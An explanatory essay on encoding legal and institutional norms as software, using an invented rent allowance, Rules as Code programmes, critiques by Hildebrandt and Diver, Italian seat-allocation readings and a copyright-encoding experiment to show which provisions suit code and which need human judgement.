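# Encoding institutional norms as computational systems rather than mechanical rules

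## What an institutional norm is and what it means to encode one

Institutional norms are the rules by which organisations and legal systems run, such as tax codes, benefit regulations, auction rules and a library's lending terms. More exactly, a norm is a directive that specifies what someone must, may or must not do, what counts as what, or who can change another's legal position. An institution is a lasting arrangement of roles, norms and procedures, such as a court, a benefits office or an auction. A norm source is the text or decision from which people take a norm, such as a statute, contract, policy or judgment. Encoding a norm means writing a version of it that a computer can process. Because norm sources use ordinary language, every encoding rests on some interpretation of the source, even if the programmer doesn't notice making one.

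Many encodings take in facts about a person and return a decision. This suits arithmetic, but the people in an institution also dispute its rules, break them, grant exceptions and occasionally replace them. Researchers who treat norms as computational systems rather than mechanical rules want the software to accommodate those activities and the people entitled to carry them out.

### Duties, counts-as rules and powers

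The most familiar norms direct behaviour. For example, a library member must return a borrowed book within a month. This is a duty, something one party must do or must not do, usually owed to another party, here the library. Deontic logicians, who formally study obligation, prohibition and permission, call it an obligation.

Other norms give a fact an institutional meaning. A raised hand counts as a bid at an auction and as a request to speak in a classroom. The philosopher John Searle put such counts-as rules into the formula "X counts as Y in context C". *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange about his theory, illustrates the formula with a piece of paper with green printing on it (X), which counts as a dollar bill (Y) in, for example, a bank in Miami (C). In *Normware engineering*, a set of lecture slides, the computer scientist Giovanni Sileno (2024) distinguishes a status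 that lasts as long as the fact it depends on from a status that an event creates. Under a parking regulation, a bicycle counts as a vehicle for as long as it is a bicycle. A raised hand creates a bid at one moment, and the bid remains after the bidder lowers her arm, so a program that treated the bid like the bicycle's status would cancel it too early.

A power is the ability to change someone's legal or institutional position by an act. Anyone can hand a late borrower a slip demanding five euros, but only a slip from the library creates a debt. *DPCL* (Sileno, van Binsbergen and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a language for specifying norms, shows how closely powers and duties are connected even in a lending library. Students and staff have the power to register as members with an identity card. Members have the power to borrow, and each loan creates a duty to return the book. If the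 borrower breaches that duty, the library gains the power to impose a fine.

English uses "may" for both permissions and powers, which obscures the difference between them. A visitor may sit in the reading room, which is a permission, and the library may fine a late borrower, which is a power. The fine changes the borrower's legal position, whereas sitting down changes no one's.

Some formal models of institutions leave powers out. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) defines an institution as a tuple ⟨Arts, Roles, Acts, Norms⟩, consisting of sets of artifacts, roles and actions, and the norms that link them. In its football example, the artifacts include a ball and two goals, and one of the norms is must((goalkeeper, defend, ownGoal)). A separate "grounding" ties the abstract game to a concrete setting, so the same institution can govern a match between robots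 and a children's game in a meadow with two trees as goalposts. The norms cover required and forbidden actions, where and in what order players act, and how many players may fill a role. None of them gives anyone the power to amend the rules of football or to rule on a disputed goal. A benefits office needs powers of this kind, although robots that only play the game do not.

### Primary and secondary rules

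In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, the fifth chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a community with no legislature, courts or officials of any kind. It lives by primary rules alone, the rules that require people to do certain things or abstain from them. Such a community would have three defects. When members doubt what the rules are, or how far one of them reaches, they have no authoritative text or official to consult. They cannot deliberately change a rule, since conduct becomes obligatory or stops being so only gradually, and in the extreme case nobody can even release a neighbour from an obligation. Disputes over whether someone has broken a rule drag on because no one has the authority to end them. Hart considered the lack of this authority a much more serious weakness than the lack of organised punishment, because historically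 many societies remedied it long before they centralised sanctions.

He remedies each defect with a secondary rule, a rule about the primary rules. A rule of recognition lets people identify which rules belong to the system, for instance by their place in an authoritative text or their enactment by a particular body. Rules of change empower someone to introduce new rules and remove old ones. Rules of adjudication empower someone to decide, by a set procedure, whether a person has broken a rule.

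Private individuals hold powers as well. Hart compared making a contract to a small act of legislation, in which two people create new duties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* treats the rules on contracts and wills as a second kind of primary rule, whereas Hart's chapter groups all power-conferring rules, public and private, separately from duty-imposing ones. For someone writing an encoding, the label matters much less than Hart's argument that nobody can sensibly restate a rule on how to make a will as an order backed by a threat.

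### An invented rent allowance

A small benefit scheme makes these distinctions easier to work with. The scheme is an invention, and no government runs it. It has five provisions:

1. The monthly payment is max(0, 150 − 0.10 × max(0, income − 1,000)) euros.
2. The tenant must report a change of income within 14 days.
3. The office may recover overpayments.
4. It may waive recovery that would be unreasonable.
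5. The tenant may object within six weeks.

A tenant with an income of 800 euros is below the threshold of 1,000, so the inner maximum is 0 and the payment is the full 150 euros. An income of 1,300 euros exceeds the threshold by 300, so the payment falls by a tenth of that, 30 euros, to 120. The payment reaches 0 at an income of 2,500 euros. At 2,600 euros the reduction would be 160, more than the allowance, so the outer maximum keeps the payment at 0 instead of −10.

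Provision 1 works as a counts-as rule: an income of 1,300 euros counts as an entitlement to 120 euros, which the office then has a duty to pay. Provision 2 places a duty on the tenant. In provisions 3, 4 and 5, the word "may" confers powers. When the office decides to recover an overpayment, it turns it into a debt. When it waives recovery, it gives up that claim, a kind of release that nobody in Hart's imaginary community could grant. On the natural reading, a tenant who objects obliges the office to reconsider its decision. The scheme contains no rule of change, so anyone who wants to know who may raise the 150 euros has to look to the body that enacted the scheme.

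### Facts in, decision out

A programmer could encode provision 1 in a single line that takes an income and returns an amount, and the other provisions in the same way, with a date check for the reporting duty and an automatic deduction for overpayments. The result would be a monolithic encoding, one program that fixes rules, interpretation, application and exceptions together and that only its developers can change. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt objects that such code combines enactment, interpretation and application in one step. Sileno (2024) sets out to answer her critique in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*.

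Suppose a tenant's income rises from 800 to 1,300 euros, but the office keeps paying her 150 euros a month for three months. She should have received 120 euros a month, so the overpayment is 3 × 30 = 90 euros. The program will calculate this correctly every time, but problems arise after the calculation.

The tenant replies that the extra 500 euros a month came from a friend who was repaying a loan, and that a repaid loan is not income. The program takes income as an input and has no step for assessing her argument. She also says she reported the change in time: she posted a letter on the tenth day, and the office received it on the sixteenth. The program can check the deadline only after someone has decided which date counts. Then she asks the office to waive recovery because she has since lost her job. The word "unreasonable" in provision 4 has open texture, meaning that nobody can settle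 in advance how it applies to every new case. A developer could write "waive anything under 50 euros", but that would be a different rule, even though it is easy to compute.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose an internal policy requires the office to recover every overpayment, another regulation forbids recovery from people in debt counselling, and the tenant is in debt counselling. Sileno points out that a system unable to resolve such a conflict may do nothing, and that doing nothing is often not neutral, because when one directive requires an act and another prohibits it, inaction fulfils the prohibition. The tenant would then keep the 90 euros without any official having decided that she should.

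Finally, the rules change. If the legislature raises the threshold to 1,100 euros from July, a tenant with an income of 1,300 becomes entitled to 130 euros, and the program will underpay her until a developer edits it. If the developer overwrites the old number, the program will give wrong results whenever the office reopens June or any earlier month.

None of these failures involves faulty logic. Sileno explains that a formal proof can guarantee that a conclusion follows from the rules and facts in the system, but not that the system includes all the relevant rules and facts or formalises them correctly. Hart had objected to a similar reduction in legal theory. He compared recasting every rule as an instruction to officials to claiming that all the rules of a game are only directions to its umpire and scorer. In Hart's analogy, a monolithic encoding of the rent allowance contains the directions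 to the scorer but lacks the rules by which a player appeals and an umpire decides.

Provision 1 can still be put into software. It is a formula, so a formula represents it well, and Sileno himself thinks standard representations are feasible in narrow areas such as calculating the amount of tax due. The objection is to treating the other four provisions as though they were formulas too.

### Programs that should perform and norms that people will break

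These examples differ in what designers expect, which Sileno describes as a contrast between performance and failure. An instruction such as a := 2 + 2 is mandatory by nature, so nobody writes a clause for the case in which the machine does not execute it. People who write norms expect failure from the start. A party may fail to do what a norm requires (a violation), or two norms in force at the same time may require incompatible things (a conflict). For Sileno, the central problem is then who will declare that a failure has occurred.

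Programs also contain many provisions for failure, from lost connections to malformed input, so the contrast is less absolute than it appears in the slides. But in ordinary error handling, the developer decides beforehand what counts as an error and what happens next. In an institution, the parties can disagree about both, and someone other than the developer has the authority to rule on them.

Sileno and colleagues use the library loan to show the difference. A simple specification marks the duty to return a book as violated once the current time passes the due date. In practice, they argue, some actor always has to monitor the loan and declare the violation. They therefore rewrite the condition so that the passing of the due date gives the lender a power to declare a violation, and the violation exists only after the lender has used that power. This adds Hart's rule of adjudication to what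 had been a comparison of two numbers. If provision 2 of the rent allowance were rewritten the same way, the tenant would be in breach only once an authorized official declared the report late, rather than automatically on the fifteenth day. At that point, she could produce her proof of posting.

According to Sileno, when a party fails to behave as expected, the possible responses include repairing the system, applying a remedy that acts on the system's environment, and in some cases dropping the directive that failed. Recovery of an overpayment is a remedy in this sense, and the waiver in provision 4 comes close to dropping the directive. An encoding with only the recovery step omits the waiver, which the norm source also provides.

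All of this is conceptual work. The library example shows that a language can express who declares a violation, but it doesn't show whether an office using such a language would make better decisions.

### Systems of agents and systems of people

In a lending library, one lender monitors one borrower, but many institutions involve more parties, some of which may be software. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) draws on a research tradition that defines an agent as a system that acts autonomously, reacts to its surroundings, takes initiative and interacts with others. A multi-agent system consists of several software agents that act with some independence and affect one another, such as bidding programs from rival firms in an online auction. The system is open if agents can come and go and its designers cannot assume that the agents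 share a goal. Ghoroghi argues that the design problem moves from the individual agent to the rules under which agents interact. In the auction, making each bidding program reliable would not settle what the auction's rules should be.

A socio-technical system is one whose behaviour depends on people, organisations and software together. The office that pays the rent allowance is an example even if its only software is the one-line formula, because the outcome of a case also depends on the caseworker who enters the income, the manager who sets the policy on waivers and the tenant, who may object. An encoding can therefore be correct line by line and still produce wrong decisions, for instance because nobody on the staff has time to read the objections. If tenants began to use software agents to report their income, the office would also have to deal with a multi-agent system.

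### From TAXMAN to normware

The idea of settling legal questions by calculation is traditionally traced to Leibniz, but experiments with programs date from the 1970s, when L. Thorne McCarty built TAXMAN to study legal reasoning in US corporate tax law. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and four colleagues published the British Nationality Act as a logic program, which is a set of statements of the form "this conclusion holds if these conditions hold". A computer can use these statements to derive answers about particular people. Both projects started from a legal text and tried to represent its content.

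Researchers on software agents came to norms by asking how independent machines can share a space. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz gave small mobile robots traffic rules, or social laws. According to Tomic and colleagues, the robots then no longer needed constant negotiation or a central controller. Others built electronic institutions, in which software admits agents to roles and applies the norms to them. In ISLANDER, an early tool for designing such institutions, agents could not violate the norms, so there was no need to declare violations.

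Rules as Code is the version of the older, text-based project used in official rule-making. It is the practice of publishing or drafting official rules both as written text and in a form that computers can execute. More languages for this kind of work have appeared, including Catala (2021) and Blawx (2022), but Sileno finds that none is generally accepted. The word "normware" comes from a 2016 workshop in Leiden on modelling norms and applying them automatically. Sileno has since widened it to cover computational artifacts and processes that coordinate behaviour, and treats normware as a level alongside hardware and software.

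The most recent work concerns agents built on large language models, for which developers have begun to write runtime enforcement and institutional governance frameworks. Ghoroghi concludes that these developers are rebuilding parts of the older research largely without contact with it, and without the theorems that took the earlier field thirty years to prove. His review is selective and argues for his own research programme, so his claim that they neglect the older work warrants some caution.

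## Deciding what to encode and what legal standing the code has

Before anyone writes code for the rent allowance, the office has to decide which of the five provisions to encode and what legal standing the code will have. These decisions depend on each other. A rough encoding of the waiver in provision 4 might help a drafter find gaps in the wording, but the office would do real damage if it used the same encoding to reject tenants' requests.

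### When the code and the text disagree

Code can serve as a drafting aid, as guidance for the public, as an administrative tool for making decisions, or as an authoritative version of the law. The choice matters most when the code and the text disagree. Suppose a tenant earns 1,305 euros a month. The formula in provision 1 gives her 119.50 euros, but the program returns 119 because the scheme has no rule on rounding and the programmer chose to round every payment down to a whole euro.

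If the program is a drafting aid, the drafter learns from the discrepancy that the scheme needs a rounding rule and can add one before enactment. If it is an online calculator that offers guidance, the tenant gets a wrong estimate but keeps her right to 119.50 euros. If it is an administrative tool, the office underpays her by 50 cents a month until somebody notices, and she can then claim the difference under the text. If the code is the authoritative version, 119 euros is the correct amount, and any text that yields 119.50 needs correcting. An institution could also give both versions equal authority, but it would then need another rule to decide which prevails.

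People don't always treat code according to its formal legal standing. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, the legal scholar Laurence Diver warns that people may take a benefits calculator's output as legally accurate when it is not. He cites the drafter Matthew Waddington, who distinguishes a program that helps people find out what an Act says from one that tells them what their rights are. Most jurisdictions publish legislation without the later case law that affects its meaning, so an encoding can follow the published text exactly and still mislead people about their rights.

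Universal Credit, a British benefit with a digital claims system, illustrates the danger for administrative tools. As Diver recounts, the Child Poverty Action Group found in 2023 that the interpretation built into the system differed from the legislation. The design also prevented staff from using the usual workarounds, such as letting someone claim early when fairness justified it. Some of the people who most needed the legislation's protection went without it, even though the legislation took legal precedence over the software.

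Diver objects most strongly to "digital-first" law, in which officials write the rules in code and generate the readable text from it. People with access to the code would know which rule the system was going to impose, while everyone else argued about the generated text. If a judge filled a gap in the coded law with a written judgment, a programmer, probably employed by the executive, would have to interpret the judgment to code it, someone could dispute that interpretation, and so on. He concludes that Rules as Code systems should never have legal effect if courts are to keep deciding cases through text. This regress is not unique to code, since officials already turn judgments into forms and manuals. But if the code were authoritative, tenants and judges would lose the enacted text they can now check the program against.

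### The case for an official version in code

Supporters of Rules as Code mostly want something less drastic. In *Cracking the Code*, a working paper from the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, Mohun and Roberts (2020) propose that governments publish an official "machine-consumable" version of some rules, which software can execute, alongside the ordinary text. At present, each business or agency that needs the rules in its software translates them itself, which duplicates work and can produce different versions. Governments also tend to consider implementation only after policy staff have settled the aims and lawyers have drafted the text. If a team coded the rules during drafting, it could model their effects before adoption. Mohun and Roberts expect faster services, more consistent decisions and lower compliance costs.

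The benefits they described were potential. In 2020 they knew of no large-scale use across a government, and they listed the code's legal status, version management and error correction as unresolved. The lack of a settled legal status is a serious omission, because an employer who loads the official rules into its payroll system needs to know whether it is liable if those rules are wrong. Without an answer, a careful employer would still pay a lawyer to check the text, which would cancel some of the promised saving. Sileno adds that a strong central standard can spread one systematic error to everyone who uses it and give organisations an excuse to deny responsibility. Separate translations also contain mistakes, but these usually differ from one translation to another.

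A more modest use of code avoids much of this trouble. *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026), from Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office, describes code as a help to people who draft, check and read legislation. The office prefers guiding people's understanding to automating decisions. Its drafters can turn a provision into if-then statements to check whether the conditions produce the intended effect. They are also using a tool that attaches pop-up definitions to defined terms, including terms defined in another law that the reader may not know about.

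Several of the claimed results require no software. The office wrote guidance on using "must", "must not" and "may", and on checking what should happen when someone breaches an obligation or exercises a power. A project to train an AI system to identify offences in legislation exposed poor drafting practices, which the office says it has since improved. Much of the benefit may therefore come from examining a rule's logic closely, whether or not anyone runs it as a program. The office reported all these results itself, and for the definitions tool it cites positive feedback from policy officers. Dedicated funding ended in mid-2025, and the office continues the project with help from volunteers.

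Other governments give code different roles:

- **New Zealand** began its Better Rules programme in 2018. It brings policy staff, drafters and software developers together early, and the end product is still ordinary legislation.
- **The Netherlands** goes further in one domain. In Diver's account, from about 2023, the tax authority runs tax rules written in RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch that a computer can execute, in its internal systems and on its website.
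- **France** has used Catala, a programming language for legislation, to code parts of its tax law.
- **In Australia**, the state of New South Wales coded a community gaming regulation in 2020 and built a compliance tool on it. A federal pilot is moving to a production platform.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues describe the New Zealand, French and Australian cases in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). They judge that most such work is still at the pilot stage and concentrates on prescriptive rules, such as those for benefit eligibility and tax calculation. They base this judgement on sources from 2021 and 2025 and warn that some programmes may have advanced further than they describe.

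### Three kinds of law and computational legalism

Hildebrandt's objection to monolithic encodings starts from a distinction between text-driven, data-driven and code-driven law. In text-driven law, people work from written sources such as statutes and judgments. In data-driven law, decisions come from statistical models, typically trained on examples. Code-driven law consists of legal norms or policies written as computer code. Written sources always leave room for dispute, because they contain open-textured terms such as "reasonableness" and "foreseeability" and people can read the same passage differently. In Sileno's summary of her argument, data-driven and code-driven law leave no such room, because a statistical model or a logical program has already settled the question.

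Normally, a legislature enacts a rule, an office applies it, and a court can later reject the office's reading. Hildebrandt argues that code-driven law serves to "fold enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke", which removes the separation between legislator, executive and court. If the programmer of the rent allowance system defines income as the sum of all deposits in a tenant's bank account, he fixes the word's meaning and applies it to every tenant before any of them can dispute it.

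Diver calls the resulting attitude computational legalism. Legalism treats laws as commands from above that people must simply follow. He contrasts it with legality, under which citizens also have some part in making the rules and in arguing over what they should mean in a particular case. A written rule has no effect until someone interprets it, so people have a chance to notice that it makes no sense in the case at hand, whereas a program executes its rule at once. Legal certainty might be an argument for computational legalism, but Sileno doubts that it delivers even that, since software has bugs and coders start from debatable premises. He thinks code can achieve certainty only if nobody can contest it.

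The objection applies more to some uses of code than to others. In his chapter for COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, Diver arranges the technologies by how much they affect law. At the low end, drafters tag the structure of a document so that software can find a particular section or show which version was in force on a given date, but the tags leave the meaning of the text open. Further along, drafters use logical models to find contradictions and impossible conditions, but the enacted law is still ordinary text. At the far end, programmers write rules in specialised languages for automatic execution, or a legislature enacts the code itself.

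A system's position on this spectrum depends partly on its design and partly on how far people treat its output as having legal effect. A drafter could use a Catala program to test a bill, and a tax office could use the same program to issue demands, but only the tax office would be giving the output legal effect. Some specialised languages look like ordinary prose, and Diver worries that readers will therefore assume they can express anything worth enacting. He suggests that such code should perhaps look more technical.

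### Whether better design answers the objection

Sileno agrees that Hildebrandt's description fits current technology, but he regards the folding as a technical gap that designers can close. They could add intervention points, where a person or body with the right power can stop, correct, overrule or change a procedure. A tenant could then appeal a decision, and a court could overrule the process that produced it.

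He also sees less contrast between the kinds of law than Hildebrandt does. People can challenge a statistical model by asking whether its training examples resemble the current cases, and a program by asking whether the coder included all the relevant rules. That is true, but these challenges depend on access. A tenant can dispute the word "income" in a scheme she has read more easily than a training label or a line of code she has never seen.

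His reply on the separation of powers works in principle, because an office that encodes a rule does not have to treat the developer's reading of it as final. The Child Poverty Action Group concluded that careful design could have avoided some of Universal Credit's pitfalls, which lends him some support.

Open texture is a harder problem. Sileno concedes that nobody can be sure of a formalisation, and that people cannot permanently fix what socially important terms refer to. So he relies on people, rather than better code, to decide what "unreasonable" means, and he wants human law to stand over computational law as higher courts stand over lower ones. He tries to limit the consequences of Hildebrandt's point about open texture without refuting it.

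How well human review limits the effect of a programmer's reading depends on which cases reach a person. Suppose the program counts repaid loans as income, and 400 tenants have received such a repayment. If ten of them object and win, the programmer's reading still applies to the other 390. An official working from the text might have noticed the problem in a file without waiting for an objection. The difference is one of degree, since offices without software also apply fixed readings through manuals and habit. But a program applies the same reading to everyone, including in unusual cases that an official might question.

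COHUBICOL points out that an appeal may be expensive, slow or limited to predetermined classes of objection. Such limits are particularly damaging here, because open texture matters most in cases that nobody foresaw. An objection form with a fixed list of reasons would again exclude the reasons nobody foresaw. To meet COHUBICOL's objection, an office would need to accept reasons in the tenant's own words and, after one tenant wins, look for others in the same position.

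Diver holds that code cannot represent the legal nature of rights and duties, however detailed the model, because rights and duties depend on a shared social world outside the computer. Sileno, by contrast, regards both institutions and computers as information-processing systems. An office doesn't have to settle this dispute to build a program that sends the question of reasonableness to an official and records her answer, because the program doesn't need to represent the concept.

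### Pairing programmable clauses with legal text

Blycha and colleagues propose another way to keep open-textured language. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would govern AI agents through contracts and similar instruments that software checks whenever an agent acts. A drafter can pair a clause in ordinary language with a programmable clause, and the two need not mean the same thing. In their example, an agent must act "as a good agent". The programmable clause requires it to call home five times every 24 hours for instructions on how many movie tickets to buy, and to buy none if no one answers.

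Blycha and colleagues contrast this with "unified" drafting, in which the code has to restate the text. Australian commentators have observed that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code and that provisions requiring judgement need a human decision-maker. Blycha and colleagues see that as a limit of unified drafting, because under their method the words "good agent" keep their ordinary legal meaning.

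When the agent acts, the programmable clause determines whether the software allows the act. When a court or another body later determines the parties' rights, the ordinary language prevails unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The software would therefore allow the purchase by an agent that made its five calls and bought only the tickets it was told to buy, but a court could still find that it had not acted as a good agent. If an ordinary-language clause has no programmable counterpart, an evaluator named in the instrument, which may be a human reviewer, an AI model or a combination, assesses the act. The parties can also have the evaluator check acts that satisfy the programmable clause and refer doubtful cases to a responsible person.

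This deals with conflicts between code and text more explicitly than Mohun and Roberts did in 2020. Its weakness is the delay between the two judgments, because if an act is irreversible, a later ruling can award compensation but can't undo it. Consent is also a problem, since the parties to a contract approve the programmable clause before it binds them, whereas a tenant has no say in the clause that a benefits office pairs with a statute. Blycha and colleagues suggest that a programmable clause attached to legislation should carry only the authority that the legislature gave it, which leaves the legislature to solve the problem.

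AULA is still a proposal, and the paper lists empirical validation among its open questions. The evidence it cites comes from a simpler system, a layer of fixed rules around four AI models that answered questions for the public sector. The layer improved every model across about 12,600 scored responses, but it checked advisory answers rather than purchases or other acts with legal consequences.

Pairing is useful for the rent allowance even without the rest of AULA. The office could leave "unreasonable" in provision 4 as it is and pair it with a clause that blocks any deduction until an official has recorded a decision on waiver. The code would then control the procedure without defining "unreasonable".

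### Sorting the five provisions

Diver points out that any rule can be formalised, so being able to code a provision is a poor reason to do it. More useful questions are what judgement the code would replace and who would be harmed by a mistake. On that basis, the work divides roughly as follows.

| Provision | Work for the program | Decision for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Payment formula | Calculate the amount from dated values | What counts as income |
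| 2. Report within 14 days | Remind the tenant and flag reports that seem late | When the income changed, when she reported it, and whether she breached the duty |
| 3. Recovery | Calculate the overpayment | Whether to recover it |
| 4. Waiver | Block deductions until someone has decided | Whether recovery would be unreasonable |
| 5. Objection within six weeks | Register every objection and alert a reviewer | Whether to accept a late one, and whether the tenant is right |

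Provision 1 is the best candidate to encode. COHUBICOL calls tax law the prime example of a domain suited to code, because it should leave little uncertainty for people to exploit, consists largely of calculation, and requires huge numbers of quick and equal decisions. The payment formula is similar on a smaller scale. Once the institution has adopted a rounding rule, the office can reasonably use this code as an administrative tool, with the text prevailing if the two conflict.

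Provision 2 requires a decision about when the 14 days start, even though it looks just as simple. A tenant's income could count as changing on the day she signs a new employment contract or on the day her first wage arrives, perhaps a month later. Until an official chooses one of these dates, the program's flag should mean only that somebody needs to look at the file.

Provision 5 uses the same arithmetic, but the office should be more cautious with it. If the program wrongly flags a report as late, the tenant receives a letter that she can answer, but if it wrongly rejects an objection, she can no longer get the other mistakes corrected. The program should therefore accept every objection and let a reviewer decide whether it was late.

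Provision 3 says the office "may recover" the amount owed. That amount is easy to compute, but deducting it automatically would turn the office's choice into a requirement. Provision 4 is the least suitable for full encoding because its standard is open-textured. The scheme does not require the office to pause recovery while an official considers a waiver, so the office should adopt that pause openly as policy rather than leave the decision to the programmer.

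### Signs of a bad choice

The clearest warning sign is that a programmer has replaced a standard with a threshold without telling anyone. With a 50-euro cut-off for waivers, the tenant who owes 90 euros would be refused without any official considering the case. A legislature might sensibly prefer a threshold because it is cheaper to apply and easier to predict. But it would have to enact one, and its members could then debate who would lose by it. If only the code changes, tenants who read the scheme will still expect an individual assessment.

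The same pressure can affect the policy itself. The Better Rules team in New Zealand reported that it is difficult to produce machine-consumable rules from a policy that wasn't developed with that output in mind. Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since 2018, and researchers say its approach favors simple rules and unambiguous terms in order to reduce officials' discretion. Diver fears that governments will neglect policies that don't fit the format. For the rent allowance, a proposal to delete provision 4 because the software can't handle it would be a sign of this.

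Success in encoding a tidy extract of legislation is also a reason for some caution. One Better Rules experiment covered a single part of one piece of legislation to keep the problem manageable, which is reasonable for a trial. But a provision's meaning also depends on case law and other statutes, which change. If an office assigns nobody to follow those changes, it will keep applying an old reading, and people may rely on the result simply because a computer produced it.

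Diver suggests that if caseworkers regularly have to work around the software to reach a fair or even workable decision, the fault probably lies in the choice to use it for those decisions. Their workarounds may help individual tenants, but they also keep decisions out of the official record, so supervisors are less likely to see them.

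## Fixing the interpretation before writing code

Provision 2 of the rent allowance gives a tenant 14 days to report a change of income. Suppose her income changes on Sunday 1 March 2026. If the scheme means calendar days, as a programmer will probably assume, the deadline is 15 March. If it means working days, and there are no public holidays, the count starts on Monday 2 March and ends on Thursday 19 March. A report on 17 March would be late under the first reading but on time under the second.

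The scheme contains no method for counting days, so the programmer chose one. Every encoding involves such choices, because a computer needs a definite operation at every step, even where the norm source allows several.

Provision 2 requires other choices too. For example, 15 March is a Sunday, and some legal systems would extend the deadline to Monday. The choices also interact. The tenant who posted her letter on the tenth day, 11 March, is late only if the office both counts calendar days and goes by the date of receipt, 17 March.

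*From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes an older view of encoding law as largely literal translation, which researchers now question.

### Clear sentences that don't fix a procedure

A gap in a law is harder to notice when every sentence is clear than when a vague word such as "unreasonable" calls for interpretation. In the July 2026 preprint *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, Coppola measured the effect of such a gap in the Italian electoral law. Crafa had already found three ways to carry out one of the law's provisions, and Coppola ran all three on the votes of the 2022 general election.

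The provision distributes 245 seats in the Chamber of Deputies among 27 constituencies. The national vote has already determined how many of these seats each party or coalition will get in total. Officials then calculate what each party's votes are worth in each constituency, for example 1.6 seats. The party receives one seat for the whole number, and the seats left over go to the parties with the largest decimal parts. A party that has already reached its national total cannot take a leftover seat. If some parties still have too many seats, a final step transfers the surplus to parties with too few.

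Each instruction makes sense alone, but the text doesn't specify whether officials should finish one constituency before starting the next. An invented example shows why this matters. Two constituencies, North and South, have three seats each, and the Red and Blue parties are each entitled to three seats in total. Red's votes are worth 1.6 seats in North and 1.7 in South, and Blue's are worth 1.4 and 1.3. Rounding down gives each party one seat in each constituency, which leaves one seat over in North and one in South. Red has the larger decimal part in both constituencies, but it already has two seats and can keep only one more.

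The three readings handle the leftover seats differently:

- Under the sequential reading, officials complete North before they turn to South. Red takes the leftover seat in North and reaches its total in South, so Blue takes the leftover seat there. If officials start with South, the result is reversed.
- Under the two-round reading, officials first hand out the whole-number seats everywhere. They then go through the constituencies again to assign the leftover seats, checking the totals as they go. The order still matters.
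- Under the reading that Italian officials use in practice, they check the totals only once, after handing out all the whole-number seats. Red takes both leftover seats, exceeds its total by one, and gives up the seat in North, where its decimal part was smaller. The order makes no difference.

Red and Blue finish with three seats each in every case, but different candidates enter parliament.

Before comparing the readings, Coppola checked his program against the official result. Using the reading that officials apply, the program matched the official result for 389 of the 391 seats it modelled. It left out the eight overseas seats and the one for the Aosta Valley. The Chamber's elections committee had placed the two mismatched seats under formal investigation in 2025. This level of agreement makes a programming error an unlikely explanation for the differences between the readings.

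When Coppola switched to the sequential reading and took the constituencies in the order of the official worksheets, four deputies lost their seats to other people. Reversing that order replaced six deputies. He then tried 1,000 random orders, which produced 560 different outcomes. In 29% of them, no rule in the text could assign one or two of the seats, and in another 9% the parties' seat totals changed. With the worksheet order, the two-round reading left two seats unassigned. Italy had this problem in 1994, 1996 and 2001, under an earlier law that used the same procedure.

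Coppola doesn't claim that officials could lawfully choose any of the three readings. A lawyer might well reject the sequential one because an election shouldn't depend on an arbitrary order of constituencies. But the lawyer would be relying on constitutional principles, official manuals and past practice, and a programmer who has only the text of the provision would not find the answer in it. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, although Coppola has made the code and data available and set out the arithmetic behind each changed seat.

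### A record of interpretive choices

An office can't anticipate every gap of this kind, but it can make the choices visible before they disappear into code. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Mark every passage of the norm source that the code will implement, including definitions and cross-references.
2. List the terms in those passages.
3. Record each interpretive choice, with its reason and its author.
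4. Agree on shared terms with everyone who will write code.
5. Have two people encode the passages independently.
6. Send their disagreements to someone with the authority to settle them.

Listing the terms also helps reveal what a provision leaves out. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), a preprint on encoding the Australian Copyright Act, recommends splitting each sentence into its subject, predicate, object and qualifiers. The Act describes copyright as the exclusive right to reproduce a work in material form. When a coder splits that sentence up, she sees that it doesn't mention who holds the right, so she has to add the copyright owner herself. In provision 2, the subject is the tenant, the predicate is "report", the object is a change of income and the qualifier is "within 14 days". The provision doesn't specify who receives the report, when the 14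 days start or when a report counts as made.

The office's record for provision 2 might then look like this:

| Question | Choice | Reason | Author and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which days count? | Calendar days, not working days | The scheme never mentions working days, and the six weeks in provision 5 include weekends | Proposed by a coder, approved by the legal officer |
| When does the count start? | The day after the change | The tenant gets 14 full days | Proposed by a coder, approved by the legal officer |
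| Does posting or receipt count? | Posting | The tenant can't control how long the post takes | Coders disagreed, settled by the legal officer |
| When did the income change? | Not coded; an official enters the date | The answer depends on the facts of each case | Referred to caseworkers |

The legal officer could reasonably have decided the first question the other way, reasoning that doubts about a deadline should favour the tenant, so the record should also keep the rejected reading. If a court later rules that the deadline is counted in working days, the office can search for the tenants whose reports it treated as late and reopen their cases.

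Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) observe in *Explainability by design* that mapping a piece of text to a rule already involves an implicit explanation of that text. A record puts the explanation in writing while the coder still remembers it. The record should be in ordinary language, because the people best able to find a legal mistake may be unable to read the code. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos encountered this difficulty with the EU's data protection regulation, where legal experts need to validate the logical formulas but are unlikely to know the notation.

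### The copyright experiment

The best-known evidence for agreeing on terms comes from a small experiment that Witt, Huggins and colleagues ran in late 2020 and reported in *Encoding legislation* (2023). Three legally trained research assistants, who had already worked together on encoding legislation, converted sections of the Australian Copyright Act into Turnip, a logic-based language. Each had up to seven and a half hours in each of two phases.

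In the first phase, they worked without contact and encoded the "fair dealing" exceptions, which let people use protected works for purposes such as research, criticism, parody and news reporting. The second phase began with a two-hour meeting in which they drafted a common list of terms. They then separately encoded three other sections, which cover what copyright is, which works have it and what infringes it.

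Witt and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of terms that two coders shared by the average number they wrote. If one coder wrote 60 terms, another wrote 40, and 10 were identical, agreement would be 10 / 50, or 20%. They calculated agreement on rules in the same way and averaged the results over the three pairs of coders.

| | Working independently | After agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
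| Terms, exact match | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, exact match | 0% | 1.01% |
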